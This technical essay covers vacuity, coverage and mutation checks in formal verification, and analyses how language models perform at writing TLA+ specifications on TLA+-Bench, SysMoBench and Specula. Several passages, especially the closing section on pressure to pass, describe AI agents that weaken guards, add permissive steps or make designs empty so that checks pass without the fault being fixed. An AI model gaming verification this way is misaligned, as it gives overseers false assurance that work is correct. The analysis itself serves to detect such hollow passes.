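Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, describe vacuity and coverage checks as *mutations*, meaning small deliberate changes. A vacuity check changes part of the property, and if the property still passes, that part didn't affect the result. A coverage check instead changes part of the design, and if the property still passes, it doesn't cover that part. Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, argues that the same analysis can therefore address both problems.

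The symmetry is easiest to see in the claim that S, the description, implies P, the property. The claim becomes harder to satisfy if P becomes stronger or S becomes weaker, that is, more permissive. A pass has room to spare if there is a stronger property P′ or a weaker description S′ for which

$$S \Rightarrow P' \Rightarrow P \qquad \text{or} \qquad S \Rightarrow S' \Rightarrow P.$$

Vacuity detection is a search for a P′, and mutation that removes a guard is a search for an S′. Flipping a value doesn't fit this pattern exactly, because it generally makes a description neither weaker nor stronger, but it also tests whether the property depends on the original value.

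*A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) studies how mutations are ordered and uses the order to generate tighter specifications automatically. Such an order can also reduce the number of mutations to test. If mutual exclusion passes with a guard deleted, it also passes with any weaker version of that guard, so those versions don't need to be tested.

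### Parts that back one another up

A part of the design can matter even if changing it alone breaks nothing. Suppose the lock server also has a flag, `free`, which is true at first. Grant sets it to false and Release sets it to true. If Grant requires both `holds = {}` and `free`, deleting either condition leaves mutual exclusion intact because the other still protects it. The mutation test would classify both conditions as uncovered, though deleting both breaks the property.

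Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, apply a theory of causation to this problem. Ordinary coverage asks whether the property would have failed if this part alone had been different. Under their definition, a part is also a *cause* of the pass if changing it would break the property after some other changes that, by themselves, break nothing. Its *degree of responsibility* is

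$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. A covered part needs none, so its responsibility is 1. Each condition on Grant has a responsibility of 1/2. If a part never makes a difference, its responsibility is 0.

In one example, every request must eventually lead to a grant, and three states contain grants that back one another up. None of the three is covered, but each has a responsibility of 1/3. Coverage alone would not distinguish them from another state whose grant plays no role in satisfying the property.

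In a system that should survive faults, a state with a responsibility of 1 is a single point of failure, while a responsibility of 1/100 may indicate needless duplication. Chockler and colleagues suggest that a designer might require every state's responsibility to be at most 1/3, so that each has at least two backups. Computing exact responsibility is NP-hard in general. Deciding whether it is at least 1/k takes time that grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of parts, which they consider feasible for k = 2 or 3.

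### What the proof used

Proof-based coverage lists the constraints used in the proof that the property holds, so it doesn't require making changes one at a time. Unsatisfiable cores provide this information for Alloy's bounded checks. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) extends the idea to proofs by induction, which cover runs of any length. Such a proof shows that a property is true initially and that every step preserves it. An *inductive validity core* is a part of the design sufficient for the proof.

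The definitions of Init, Request, Grant and Release on the lock server contain 13 conditions. The proof of mutual exclusion needs only five:

| Definition | Conditions the proof needs |
|---|---|
| Init | `holds = {}` |
| Request | `holds' = holds` |
| Grant | `holds = {}` and `holds' = holds \cup {c}` |
| Release | `holds' = holds \ {c}` |

Initially, nobody holds the lock. Request doesn't change who holds it, Grant adds one holder when there is none, and Release can only remove one. Deleting any of these five conditions would allow two holders.

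The eight conditions are unused for different reasons. Grant's condition `c \in waiting` is unused because a property is missing. Without this condition, the server could give the lock to a client that never asked, which OnlyAfterAsking forbids. Request's condition `c \notin waiting` is a harmless detail. Without it, a waiting client could ask again, but `waiting` is a set, so adding the same client twice changes nothing.

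An unused condition can also be an over-constraint. On the server where clients can request the lock only while it is free, the extra condition on Request appears in the unused list. Vacuity detection and state coverage both missed this mistake. The list doesn't show that the condition is a mistake, but it gives a reviewer a specific line to question.

Tomb and Joshi's *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) applies the method to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their tool labels each statement, and the solver reports which labels its proof used. In one example, a function is specified to return a position strictly between two others. When the two are adjacent, no such position exists, so Dafny can prove anything after the call, including that an element of the list 42, 43 equals 45. The tool reports that assertion as uncovered.

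Another example is a binary search that Dafny checks only for out-of-bounds array access. The tool reports that the proof doesn't need the array to be sorted, and that the property doesn't constrain what the search returns. In tests on a large body of industrial Dafny code, Tomb and Joshi found that the analysis added a modest amount of computation. *ProofPulse* (2026) offers interactive coverage analysis for Dafny.

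Proof-based coverage and mutation can disagree. A core that isn't minimal makes coverage look higher than it is, although Tomb and Joshi had not seen this cause trouble in practice. Conditions that back each other up also complicate the result. On the lock server with the `free` flag, a minimal core contains only one of Grant's two protective conditions, and which one depends on the proof the solver finds.

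### Three kinds of mutation test

The benchmark TLA+-Bench and the training project TLA-Prover both use mutation tests on generated designs. How to interpret such a test depends on whether the mutation weakens the property, strengthens or otherwise alters it, or changes the design. The next table shows each kind of mutation for mutual exclusion on three versions of the lock server, all of which pass the original property.

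| Mutation | Correct server | Grant can never happen | Clients can ask only while the lock is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the property to "at most two clients hold the lock" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Strengthen it to "nobody holds the lock" | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Replace it with its opposite, "both clients hold the lock" | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Delete the condition on `holds` from Grant | Fails | Fails | Fails |

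Weakening a property that has passed reveals nothing new, because any design that satisfies the original property also satisfies the weaker one, however empty the design is. Weakening is useful after a failure, when it can show which part of a requirement the design violates.

Strengthening or altering the property can reveal missing behaviour, but only if the new formula rules out that behaviour. For example, the deliberately false invariant "nobody holds the lock" exposed the dead Grant in TLC. By contrast, the opposite of mutual exclusion fails in the initial state of every version, because nobody holds the lock there. An invariant and its opposite can both pass only if there are no reachable states, so a test that replaces an invariant with its opposite and counts a failure as success will accept nearly any design, including one in which nothing happens.

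Mutating the design tests whether the properties constrain the part that changed, but a property failure after the mutation doesn't show that the original design does anything useful. In the version where Grant is never enabled, the faulty guard is `holds # {}`. Deleting that guard enables Grant without any protection, so both clients can get the lock and mutual exclusion fails. The test gives the same result on the correct server, even though no client could get the lock in the faulty version before the mutation.

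A pass after a change to the design also needs interpretation. The guards of the correct server contain five conditions. If the author checks all three properties and deletes one condition at a time, only the two deletions in Grant cause a failure. Two of the others only allow steps that change nothing. The last, removing `c \notin holds` from Request, lets a client ask for its next turn while it still has the lock, which may or may not be acceptable. The score is only two out of five even though the design is correct and the properties are reasonable, so a low score is weak evidence of a problem.

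In the server where clients can request the lock only while it is free, deleting that restriction corrects the design, and all three properties still pass. A reviewer can use this result to find the faulty line without first having to think of requests made while the lock is held. But the properties also still pass when some harmless conditions are deleted, so only someone who knows how the lock should work can tell that this one is a mistake.

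## How often generated TLA+ specifications pass without content

The lock servers in the previous sections show how an empty pass can arise. TLA+-Bench, a benchmark that researchers at Loyola University Chicago released in July 2026, provides some numbers on how often language models produce one. The researchers asked six language models to write TLA+ from English descriptions, ran TLC on the results, and examined the designs that passed.

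### How TLA+-Bench grades a design

The benchmark contains 1,300 specifications from 13 public code repositories. For 403 of them, it includes a configuration file with which TLC accepts the specification. For the other 897, the researchers confirmed only that the syntax is valid. Of the 403, 146 describe systems, and the experiment started with those. The researchers removed 46 that have a single reachable state, because they expected every language model to pass those. They rated the remaining 100 as basic (35), intermediate (34) or advanced (31).

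Each of the 100 tasks then went through the same steps:

1. GPT-5 described the original specification in about 90 words.
2. Each language model received this description and wrote a complete TLA+ module. It had one attempt, and saw neither the configuration file nor any output from TLC.
3. SANY, the standard TLA+ parser, checked the syntax.
4. TLC checked the module with the *original* configuration file, a limit of five minutes and the deadlock check on.

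The researchers counted an output as correct if TLC finished its search without an error. Annotators, some of them members of the team, judged 83% of a sample of the descriptions fully faithful to the original, 14% partly faithful and 3% unfaithful.

As a result of the fourth step, the language model writes both the design and the formula that tests it. The configuration file lists properties only by name, and TLC looks up each definition in the module it is checking. If the file lists an invariant named `Safety`, TLC checks the design against whatever formula the language model gave that name, however weak.

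The names also have to match. One of the 100 specifications is HourClock, a clock that goes through twelve hours:

```
HCini  ==  hr \in 1..12
HCnxt  ==  hr' = IF hr # 12 THEN hr + 1 ELSE 1
HC     ==  HCini /\ [][HCnxt]_hr
```

Its configuration file lists `HC` as the specification and `HCini` as an invariant. One language model wrote a clock with the same logic but named the specification `Spec` and made the range of hours a constant. The file didn't list `Spec` or give the constant a value, so TLC couldn't load the module, and a sound design was counted as a failure. The same problem casts doubt on the reason for removing the 46 single-state specifications, since a language model would have had to match their names too.

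### Pass rates and failures

The next table gives the results as percentages of the 100 specifications. For the last column, the researchers repeated the experiment with the names of the constants and properties in the prompt.

| Language model | Valid syntax | Passes TLC | Passes TLC when given the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | 19% |
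| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 29% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 0% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 1% | 3% |

The researchers analysed the passes of the first three models, which they call the frontier models. These passed in 30 of 300 attempts (10.0%), and in 56 (18.7%) when given the names. With one attempt per specification, their estimate of the 95% margin of error is roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. The order of the three is only tentative because of this margin, and because Gemini ran with no randomness while the others ran at their default settings.

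Of the 30 passes, 26 were on basic specifications, which cover small designs. The three language models passed 25% of their attempts at this level and 2% at each of the two harder levels.

The failures fall into these categories:

| Outcome | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4 | 10 | 16 | 30 |
| Names don't match the configuration | 71 | 42 | 61 | 174 |
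| Invalid syntax | 11 | 37 | 13 | 61 |
| Malformed temporal formula | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Invariant violated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Liveness property violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error while evaluating a state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Out of time or memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

TLC passed only 10% of the outputs, mostly because the three largest categories of failure end a run before it explores any states. Of the 44 outputs outside those categories, TLC passed 30 and found a violated invariant in only three, or 1% of all outputs. In the EV7 project, by contrast, the engineers found most of their errors through failed checks.

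So few violations could mean that the designs were sound, that they did too little to violate any invariant, or that the invariants were too weak to catch errors.

### What the 30 passes contained

The researchers screened the 30 passes and called a pass *substantive* if it met three conditions: the design has more than one reachable state, the property TLC checked is not a tautology, and the property is more than a *type invariant*, which only limits the values each variable can take. Twelve passes met all three. In nine others, the design never left its initial state. In the remaining nine, the design reached other states, but TLC checked only a type invariant. None of the 30 relied on a literal tautology.

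The researchers also applied a mutation test, which five passes survived. They present the results as a range of possible success rates:

| What counts as correct | Outputs out of 300 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| TLC passes, with the names supplied (a separate set of outputs) | 56 | 18.7% |
| TLC passes | 30 | 10.0% |
| TLC passes and the pass is substantive | 12 | 4.0% |
| TLC passes and the pass survives the mutation test | 5 | 1.7% |

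The nine designs that never left their initial state are the clearest evidence of empty passes. Every original specification in the test has more than one state, so these designs are missing behaviour. The deadlock check was on and would have reported a design in which no action is possible, so these nine presumably allow a step that changes nothing, as does the lock server whose author avoided the deadlock report with an `UNCHANGED` line.

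The nine passes with only a type invariant are weaker evidence. HourClock's invariant can catch an error: if the clock failed to return to 1 after 12, `hr` would reach 13 and TLC would report a violation. This contradicts the researchers' argument that such an invariant holds by construction and rules out nothing about the system's behaviour. The original configuration file also determines which names TLC checks, and HourClock's lists only `HCini`, so even an exact copy of the original would fail the screen. Some of these nine designs may therefore be faithful versions of specifications whose authors checked very little. Of the benchmark's 403 configuration files, 112 name no property.

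The screen can also accept a design that is nearly empty. One example is the lock server on which Grant can never happen, with an added step that changes nothing so that TLC reports no deadlock. This server has four reachable states, and mutual exclusion is neither a tautology nor a type invariant, so the pass would count as substantive even though nobody ever gets the lock. The screen doesn't check whether every action happens, or whether the design allows everything in the description. The number of meaningful passes could therefore be higher or lower than twelve.

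Counting only designs that never move, nine of the 30 passes (30%) are empty. If the passes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 48%. The true uncertainty is wider because the three language models often succeeded on the same tasks, and at most 19 of the 100 specifications account for all 30 passes.

### The mutation test

The lowest figure in the range, 1.7%, comes from a test that doesn't measure what the researchers intended. For each pass, they replaced every invariant named in the configuration file with the formula `TRUE` and ran TLC again. They called the pass vacuous if the new run succeeded, and concluded that the invariants had been constraining the design if it failed.

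`TRUE` is the weakest possible invariant, and weakening a property that has passed cannot make it fail. A new run with `TRUE` in place of the original invariant should therefore pass whether or not the original was important.

It is therefore unsurprising that 13 of the 18 passes with an invariant to replace did not survive. The most likely reason the other five survived is that their modules use the invariant's definition elsewhere, so replacing it changes the design as well as the property. In HourClock, for example, `HCini` is both the invariant and the initial condition, so `hr` has no starting value after the replacement. TLC stops with an error and the pass survives, even though TLC has found no violation.

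A definition that also appears in a guard could have a similar effect, because replacing it would allow new steps. A replacement that makes a module's syntax invalid could also have this effect, if the grader counts any failed run as a survival.

The next table compares the screen with the mutation test on four designs. The two faulty lock servers include a step that changes nothing.

| Design and invariant | Reachable states | Substantive? | After replacement with `TRUE` |
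|---|---|---|---|
| Correct lock server, mutual exclusion | 8 | Yes | Passes, so labelled vacuous |
| Grant can never happen, mutual exclusion | 4 | Yes | Passes, so labelled vacuous |
| Request can never happen, mutual exclusion | 1 | No | Passes, so labelled vacuous |
| Original HourClock, `HCini` | 12 | No | Error, so survives |

The researchers describe the mutation test as stricter than the screen. On these examples, it gives the same label to a good design and two broken ones. It accepts only HourClock, which the screen rejects.

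This account of the five survivors is an inference from the published description of the test, not from the grader's code. It would be easy to check by rerunning the five modules and reading TLC's error messages, which would show why each run failed. The researchers have released the language models' outputs, and AI4FM, the group's project on AI and formal methods, lists a public evaluation harness, `tla_benchmark`, on its *Software and Datasets* page.

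If the inference is right, the 1.7% means only that in five of the 300 outputs, the checked definition was used elsewhere in the module. It is not an estimate of how many designs verify something meaningful, or even a reliable lower bound, since a survivor may also have little content. Another 12 passes had no invariant to replace because their configuration files named only temporal properties, and the researchers counted them as not surviving.

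A useful test would make the property harder to satisfy. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) alters the invariant and requires TLC to find a counterexample, which at least rules out invariants that are always true.

Without the mutation test, the range on the same 300 outputs is 10.0% to 4.0%, much narrower than the elevenfold range the researchers report. The 18.7% is comparable only with the 10.0%, because it comes from different outputs and the researchers didn't screen the 56 passes among them.

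### What a bare pass rate leaves out

An earlier study by the same group, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), gives pass rates without any such screen. The researchers tested 30 language models on 26 specifications from the TLA+ Foundation's public examples. They ran each of the 25 open-weight models on every specification with four kinds of prompt, for a total of 2,600 runs. The study's main result is that up to 26.6% of outputs had valid syntax, but only 8.6% passed TLC.

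The 26.6% and 8.6% figures come from different prompts. The first is 173 of 650 outputs with *few-shot* prompting, which includes three worked examples. The second is 56 of 650 with *progressive* prompting, which adds guidance on each part of a specification in turn. Progressive prompting produced valid syntax in 24.9% of outputs.

With the other three kinds of prompt, no open-weight language model produced a specification that passed TLC. These failures are weak evidence about the designs, because the study attributes at least 97% of them to its own infrastructure. For instance, TLC often couldn't find a module that the specification imported.

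Bisharat and colleagues state on their summary page that runs passed only with progressive prompting and that the best result across all 30 language models was 8.6%. Their results for five commercial models contradict both claims. With few-shot prompting, those models passed 15 of 130 runs, and GPT-5 alone passed seven of 26 (27%).

Several patterns in the 56 progressive passes give a reviewer reason to inspect the designs. The most successful language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, passed with 14 of its 15 syntactically valid outputs. Qwen3 30B passed with ten of 11 and Phi-4-mini with all four. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B had 18 valid outputs, none of which passed. The smaller models may have nearly always written a sound design once they had the syntax right, or they may have written modules containing little that could fail a check.

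Task difficulty also seems to have mattered less than one would expect. Four of the 25 open-weight language models passed on MultiPaxos, a protocol for getting several machines to agree on a series of values. Only one passed on Majority, an algorithm that looks for the most common element in a list. These counts are small, but on TLA+-Bench, much stronger models passed almost nothing beyond the basic level.

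TLC's failures are informative too. The study lists 122 of them under progressive prompting. In 110 cases TLC rejected the configuration, and in the other 12 it couldn't find a module. None was a counterexample, so there is no sign that TLC ever refuted a design in these runs. (The counts don't quite add up, since 56 passes and 122 failures make 178, while only 162 outputs had valid syntax.)

Bisharat and colleagues call a TLC pass "semantic correctness" but didn't screen the passes for designs that never leave their initial state or invariants that are trivially true. All 56 passes could therefore be good designs, or most could be vacuous. The number of reachable states, which TLC prints after every run, would have helped distinguish these cases.

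### The age of the results and the role of memory

The researchers ran the three frontier language models on TLA+-Bench in July 2026, but all three date from 2025 and are older than the leading models of December 2026, so the pass rates are probably out of date. The share of empty passes may have changed too, though not necessarily in the same direction as the pass rate, because it also depends on which additional tasks newer models pass.

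Newer results on a related task suggest fast progress. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post by a member of the team behind the benchmark of the same name, describes AI agents that write proofs for existing TLA+ specifications. The TLA+ Proof System, a separate program, checks the proofs. The benchmark has 265 proof targets from 95 specifications of real systems and protocols, and the best language model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest. The blogger writes that until recently almost nobody proved TLA+ designs, because it took so much expertise and effort.

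This figure isn't comparable with the pass rates above, since the agents started from finished specifications and could use the proof checker and model checkers. A proof covers every choice of constants, so a pass can't depend on checking too few clients. But a valid proof, like a successful run of TLC, is still empty if the specification allows no behaviours or its property is always true.

The TLA+-Bench results are also harder to interpret because the specifications come from public repositories, so the language models may have seen them in training. *ALIAS* (2026) investigates this with 111 tasks from the benchmark and renamed copies of them. TLC can confirm that a renamed specification keeps the behaviours of the original, so renaming changes the task only for a language model that relies on recall rather than on the description.

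Recall could matter a great deal on this benchmark because a pass requires exact names. The description of HourClock mentions `HCini` and `HCnxt` but not `HC`, which the configuration file also needs, so a language model has to guess or remember that name to pass. HourClock is also well known, as it is the first example in Lamport's book *Specifying Systems*.

A specification that a language model has memorized at least has the content of the original. If some of the 12 substantive passes came from memorized specifications, the share of empty passes could be higher for systems that nobody has specified before, and those are the systems engineers are most likely to want a language model's help with.

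## Generated designs compared with running systems

On TLA+-Bench, a language model writes both the design and the definitions of the properties that TLC checks, so either can be empty. A running system offers an independent standard, because a design of it should at least allow its observed behavior. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the source code of eleven real systems and compared the resulting designs with recordings of those systems running.

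Four of the eleven are parts of the Asterinas operating system: three kinds of lock and a ring buffer. Four are distributed systems, including ZooKeeper's leader election and two implementations of Raft, one from the database Etcd and one from Redis. The Raft protocol keeps the logs of several servers identical by electing a leader. The remaining three are a queue, a lock server and a key-value store, all with Go code generated by the PGo compiler. Each task lists the actions the design must include and the details it should leave out.

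### The four measures

The benchmark scores every design as follows:

$$\text{syntax}=\frac{\text{actions that parse}}{\text{actions in the design}} \qquad \text{runtime}=\frac{\text{actions that TLC took without an error}}{\text{actions in the design}}$$

$$\text{conformance}=\frac{\text{code actions replayed without an error}}{\text{actions recorded in the code}} \qquad \text{invariants}=\frac{\text{invariants that hold}}{\text{invariants supplied}}$$

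A design that parses as a whole gets 100% for syntax, and any other design gets at most 50%. TLC runs only the designs that parse, and only those that run without errors get the last two scores. The runtime score is TLC's action coverage as a percentage. "Invariants" here include liveness properties.

To measure conformance, the researchers add logging statements to the system's code, run it, and have TLC look for a path through the design that matches the log. If TLC finds no such path, the system did something the design forbids.

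Comparing a design with logs from the running system tests directly for over-constraint. In the faulty lock server design, clients can request the lock only while it is free, a mistake that vacuity detection and state coverage both missed. Suppose the real server's log shows client a requesting the lock, a getting it, and then client b requesting it. The design allows the first two events but not the third. The comparison reveals the mistake even if nobody anticipated this situation, as long as it occurred during logging.

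Together, conformance and invariants squeeze the design from two sides:

$$\text{recorded runs} \;\subseteq\; \text{runs the design allows} \;\subseteq\; \text{runs the properties allow}.$$

Removing behaviour from a design makes the second inclusion (the system can do everything the design allows) easier to satisfy and the first (the design allows everything the system does) harder. Adding behaviour does the opposite. An author who sees only one of the two results can always improve it by removing or adding too much behaviour, which makes the design less accurate.

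### Invariants that the author never sees

The benchmark supplies the properties as templates, each with a description, a formal definition and an example in TLA+. After the design is finished, a separate call to a language model rewrites the templates to use the design's names. The prompt for the design's author omits these templates and forbids defining invariants. The author therefore can't write a weak property or adjust the design to satisfy a known one.

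The language model that adapts the templates could still weaken them by accident. Cheng and colleagues inspected its output and found no mistakes, and ten variants of two designs known to be correct all got full marks. That experiment shows that good designs pass, but not that the adapted properties catch bad ones.

The supplied properties can also be weak. One property for the spinlock, a lock whose waiting threads keep retrying, requires the system to eventually reach a state in which all threads are idle. Taken literally, this is true of any design in which all threads start out idle. If the template's formula instead requires all threads to be idle again and again, a correct spinlock can violate it, because threads may take turns so that one is always busy.

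Hiding the properties does nothing about over-constraint, since a design that does almost nothing can satisfy properties its author has never seen.

### High invariant scores on Etcd Raft

The 2025 results for Etcd's Raft code show how this works out. The researchers tried several agents, or ways of prompting a language model. The basic agent gave it the source code and the task. The translation agent had it convert the code statement by statement and then assembled a design from the pieces. Each agent had five attempts, with up to three rounds of corrections, and the researchers reported the best result. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 never got as far as the last two measures on this system. Claude Sonnet 4 did, with both agents:

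| Agent | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25.00% | 7.69% | 69.23% |
| Translation | 66.67% | 15.38% | 92.31% |

With the basic agent, TLC never executed three quarters of the design's actions. The conformance score is what one matching action out of 13 would give, and the invariant score corresponds to nine properties out of 13. When most of the protocol never runs, most of the ways to break it never occur either, so a score of 69% or 92% doesn't by itself show that a Raft design is mostly correct. For example, a design that never elects a leader satisfies Raft's central property, that no term has two leaders.

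The paper prints a design of exactly this sort, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote with the translation agent. When a server handles a request for its vote, the design is supposed to remove the request `m` from the set of messages and add a response. Simplified, it contains these lines:

```
/\ messages' = messages \cup {response}
/\ messages' = messages \ {m}
```

The first line keeps `m` in the set and the second removes it. No set satisfies both, so the action can never happen. Helwer's authorization system had the same mistake, where one step had to add and remove the same permission. Without responses, no server becomes a candidate, so there is never a leader, and the actions that need a leader can't happen either. By my count of the printed text, only three of the eleven actions can occur.

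 They are the election timeout, the counter leading up to it, and the call for a preliminary vote. All three can repeat forever, so TLC reports no deadlock. (This is probably not the design that scored 66.67%, since three out of eleven is 27%.)

A design can also execute all of its actions and still fail to match the running system. On PGo's queue, the translation agent's designs from all four language models executed 100% of their actions and satisfied 100% of the invariants, but matched 0% of the code's actions. All nine of the agent's designs across the three PGo systems scored 0%, which could reflect a systematic mismatch between the designs' level of detail and the logs. However, a match was possible on the queue, because Claude Sonnet 4's design with the basic agent reached 33.33%, although it satisfied none of the invariants.

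### Why liveness properties fail more often

With the basic agent, the designs violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Designs that do too little would produce this pattern, but so would missing fairness assumptions.

Cheng and colleagues examined the counterexamples for two systems and found a different cause in each. On the spinlock, 68 of the 70 liveness violations came from fairness assumptions. In 42 of these, the assumption was too broad, for instance because it covered all of Next, which lets one thread starve another. On Etcd Raft, they attributed the violations to missing or wrong logic and to conflicting updates like the one above. The fairness assumptions were generally wrong there too, but the designs got stuck before those assumptions had any effect.

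The researchers take the gap between safety and liveness as evidence that language models are weak at temporal reasoning. The spinlock results fit that interpretation, but the Etcd results fit it less well, because two contradictory assignments in one step are an ordinary logical error, and a low rate of safety violations in such designs does not indicate quality.

### The 2026 rerun

In May 2026, the benchmark's developers described new results on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers. They started with a design of Etcd that Claude had written some months earlier. It parsed and ran, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with little that was specific to Etcd. A successful check of such a design need not be vacuous, but it is evidence about Raft as published and would not reveal a bug that Etcd's programmers added.

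The developers had also changed how they measure conformance. They now cut each log into windows of a state, an action and the next state, and test each window separately. One mismatch no longer prevents them from checking the rest of the log, and each action gets its own pass rate. But a window can start in a state that the design never reaches, so this method can miss errors that replaying the whole log would catch. On the lock server where Request can never happen, the windows for Grant and Release would all pass, although the design never leaves its initial state. The runtime score would reveal the problem.

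According to the article, language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%, and invariant scores from 16% to 81%. Gemini 3.1 ranked highest.

The averages are hard to reconcile with the leaderboard. Data from SysMoBench dated late April 2026 lists eleven language models, whose scores average about 70% on conformance and 62% on invariants. Here are some of the entries:

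| Author of the designs | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specula, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.7% | 85.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.8% | 88.3% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 68.2% | 78.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 31.8% | 44.6% | 18.6% |

The ranges roughly agree with the article, but some individual results don't. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score on Redis Raft is 25% in the article and 74.8% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's figures come from a file of "repaired" results, so the developers may have corrected or rescored them, but neither source explains the difference. A comment in the data file also describes all the numbers as placeholders, so the averages are a rough guide at best until these problems are resolved.

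Whichever figures are right, the lopsided pattern of the 2025 Etcd results is no longer typical. Eight of the eleven language models on the leaderboard score higher on conformance than on invariants. The new way of measuring conformance may explain part of this difference, but the difference also suggests that some designs now allow too much.

### A guard that real elections run into

The article's best example is a design of ZooKeeper's leader election by Claude Sonnet, which allows too little in one place and too much in another. ZooKeeper servers elect a leader in numbered rounds. Each server stores its current round in `logicalClock`, and each message carries its sender's round as `electionEpoch`. The design's action for handling a message has this guard:

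```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

If server s is in round 1 and a message arrives from round 2, the guard disables the action because 2 is greater than 1, so the server can't process the message. The real server raises its clock to 2 and then processes the message. According to the SIGOPS article, this happens in every election round, so the guard removes states that real elections routinely pass through.

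Yang asked about this situation on the TLA+ forum. The action still happens for messages from the same round or an earlier one, so its coverage isn't zero. A recorded election exposes the mistake at once, because the log contains a step from round 1 to round 2 that the design can't make.

The design's other mistake is keeping old votes. A ZooKeeper server stores one vote per sender and replaces it when a new one arrives, but the design adds every vote to a set. If a server changes its vote between rounds, the design may count that server twice, which can lead to states that the real system never enters. TLC could then report a violation that isn't a bug in ZooKeeper.

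### Specula and full scores

Specula, an agent by many of the same researchers, earned the leaderboard's perfect scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% overall without it, so the procedure around the language model accounts for the difference. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes that procedure as a loop in which the agent writes a design from the code, adds logging to the system, and replays the logs. If a replay fails, the agent repairs the design or the logging, and then runs TLC on the result.

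Checking designs only by replaying logs would push the agent towards designs that allow too much. The researchers found that agents tend to make a log fit by weakening guards or adding permissive steps. In a design of Kudu's Raft code, an agent let an incoming message always overwrite the end of a server's log. Every recorded run then replayed successfully, but a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. TLC found this error by checking a property that forbids servers to disagree about such entries. In the correct repair, a message overwrites entries only if they conflict with it. If an agent instead tightens the design too much to avoid a violation, the logs no longer replay.

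Specula also includes a program that checks whether each action assigns every variable exactly once. This catches contradictions like the one in the printed Etcd design, which neither the parser nor TLC reports as an error.

The full scores are evidence against the view that language models can't describe complex systems accurately. However, Specula improves its designs with the same kinds of checks that SysMoBench uses for grading, so high scores there are to be expected. The bugs it found are more independent evidence. Cheng and colleagues report that Specula, using Claude Opus 4.8, found 249 bugs in 48 systems and reproduced all the bugs in the actual code. Model checking exposed 200 of them. The researchers had reported 89 to the systems' developers, who had confirmed 68. An empty design has no counterexamples, so the designs whose counterexamples recurred in running code had content,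 at least along the paths that led to the bugs.

A successful check by Specula needs more careful interpretation. For each scenario, the agent derives a smaller design that deliberately omits some behaviour, for example by setting the number of crashes to 0. Any violation in the smaller design is also a violation in the full one, which is enough for finding bugs. But a pass with no crashes does not show whether the full design behaves correctly after a crash.

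Specula's agents also write the properties and may revise them, which brings back a risk that SysMoBench avoids by hiding its invariants. Revising a property is sometimes right. The usual Raft property requires agreed entries to be in permanent storage, but MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as agreed once a majority of servers have it in memory. Specula therefore used a weaker property for MongoDB. Specula requires its agents to cite code, documents or past changes as evidence for each property, and a reviewer can check those citations.

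### What the logs leave out

A log contains only what happened during recording. In one SysMoBench run, an action of the Asterinas read-write lock had no windows because the test never called that part of the code. An action with no data is visible in the results, but a missing case within an action is not. For example, if clients in a test of the lock server take turns, so that none of them requests the lock while it is taken, every window for Request passes on the server with the over-strong guard. Rare combinations of crashes and delays are the least likely to appear in a log, yet they are a main reason for using a model checker.

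Logs and designs also simplify the system's state. SysMoBench may represent a server's log by its length and the term of its last entry. An action that reads an entry in the middle then has no value to compare, so the developers relax such comparisons by hand.

Fairness is a further gap. A recording is finite, and fairness assumptions concern infinite behaviours. Suppose the author of the lock server defines a step that clears the waiting list, leaves it out of Next, and assumes weak fairness for it:

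```
Reset  ==  waiting # {}  /\  waiting' = {}  /\  holds' = holds
```

Next still allows every step of the real server, so all recordings replay. But the fairness assumption rules out every behaviour in which a client starves, as it did on the server with Grant missing from Next. The liveness property that should catch the problem therefore passes vacuously, so none of the supplied properties reveals it.

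## What pressure to pass does to a generated design

The language models on TLA+-Bench had one attempt each and never received TLC's output, so they were under no pressure to produce empty passes. In practice, a language model often receives the verdict and can revise its work. Specula's agents edit a design until it passes TLC and matches the logs, and some training methods reward a language model for designs that pass. The risk of an empty pass then depends on how many of the possible edits lead to a pass and how few of those repair the fault.

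### Six edits that turn a failure into a pass

Suppose the lock server's Grant ignores the current holder:

```
Grant(c)   ==  /\ c \in waiting                      \* holds = {} is missing
               /\ waiting' = waiting \ {c}
               /\ holds' = holds \cup {c}
```

Both clients can ask for the lock and both can get it, so TLC refutes `Cardinality(holds) <= 1` with a run of four steps. Each of the following edits makes the check pass:

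| Edit | Distinct states | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Add `holds = {}` to Grant | 8 | Repaired |
| Add `holds # {}` to Grant | 4 | Nobody ever gets the lock |
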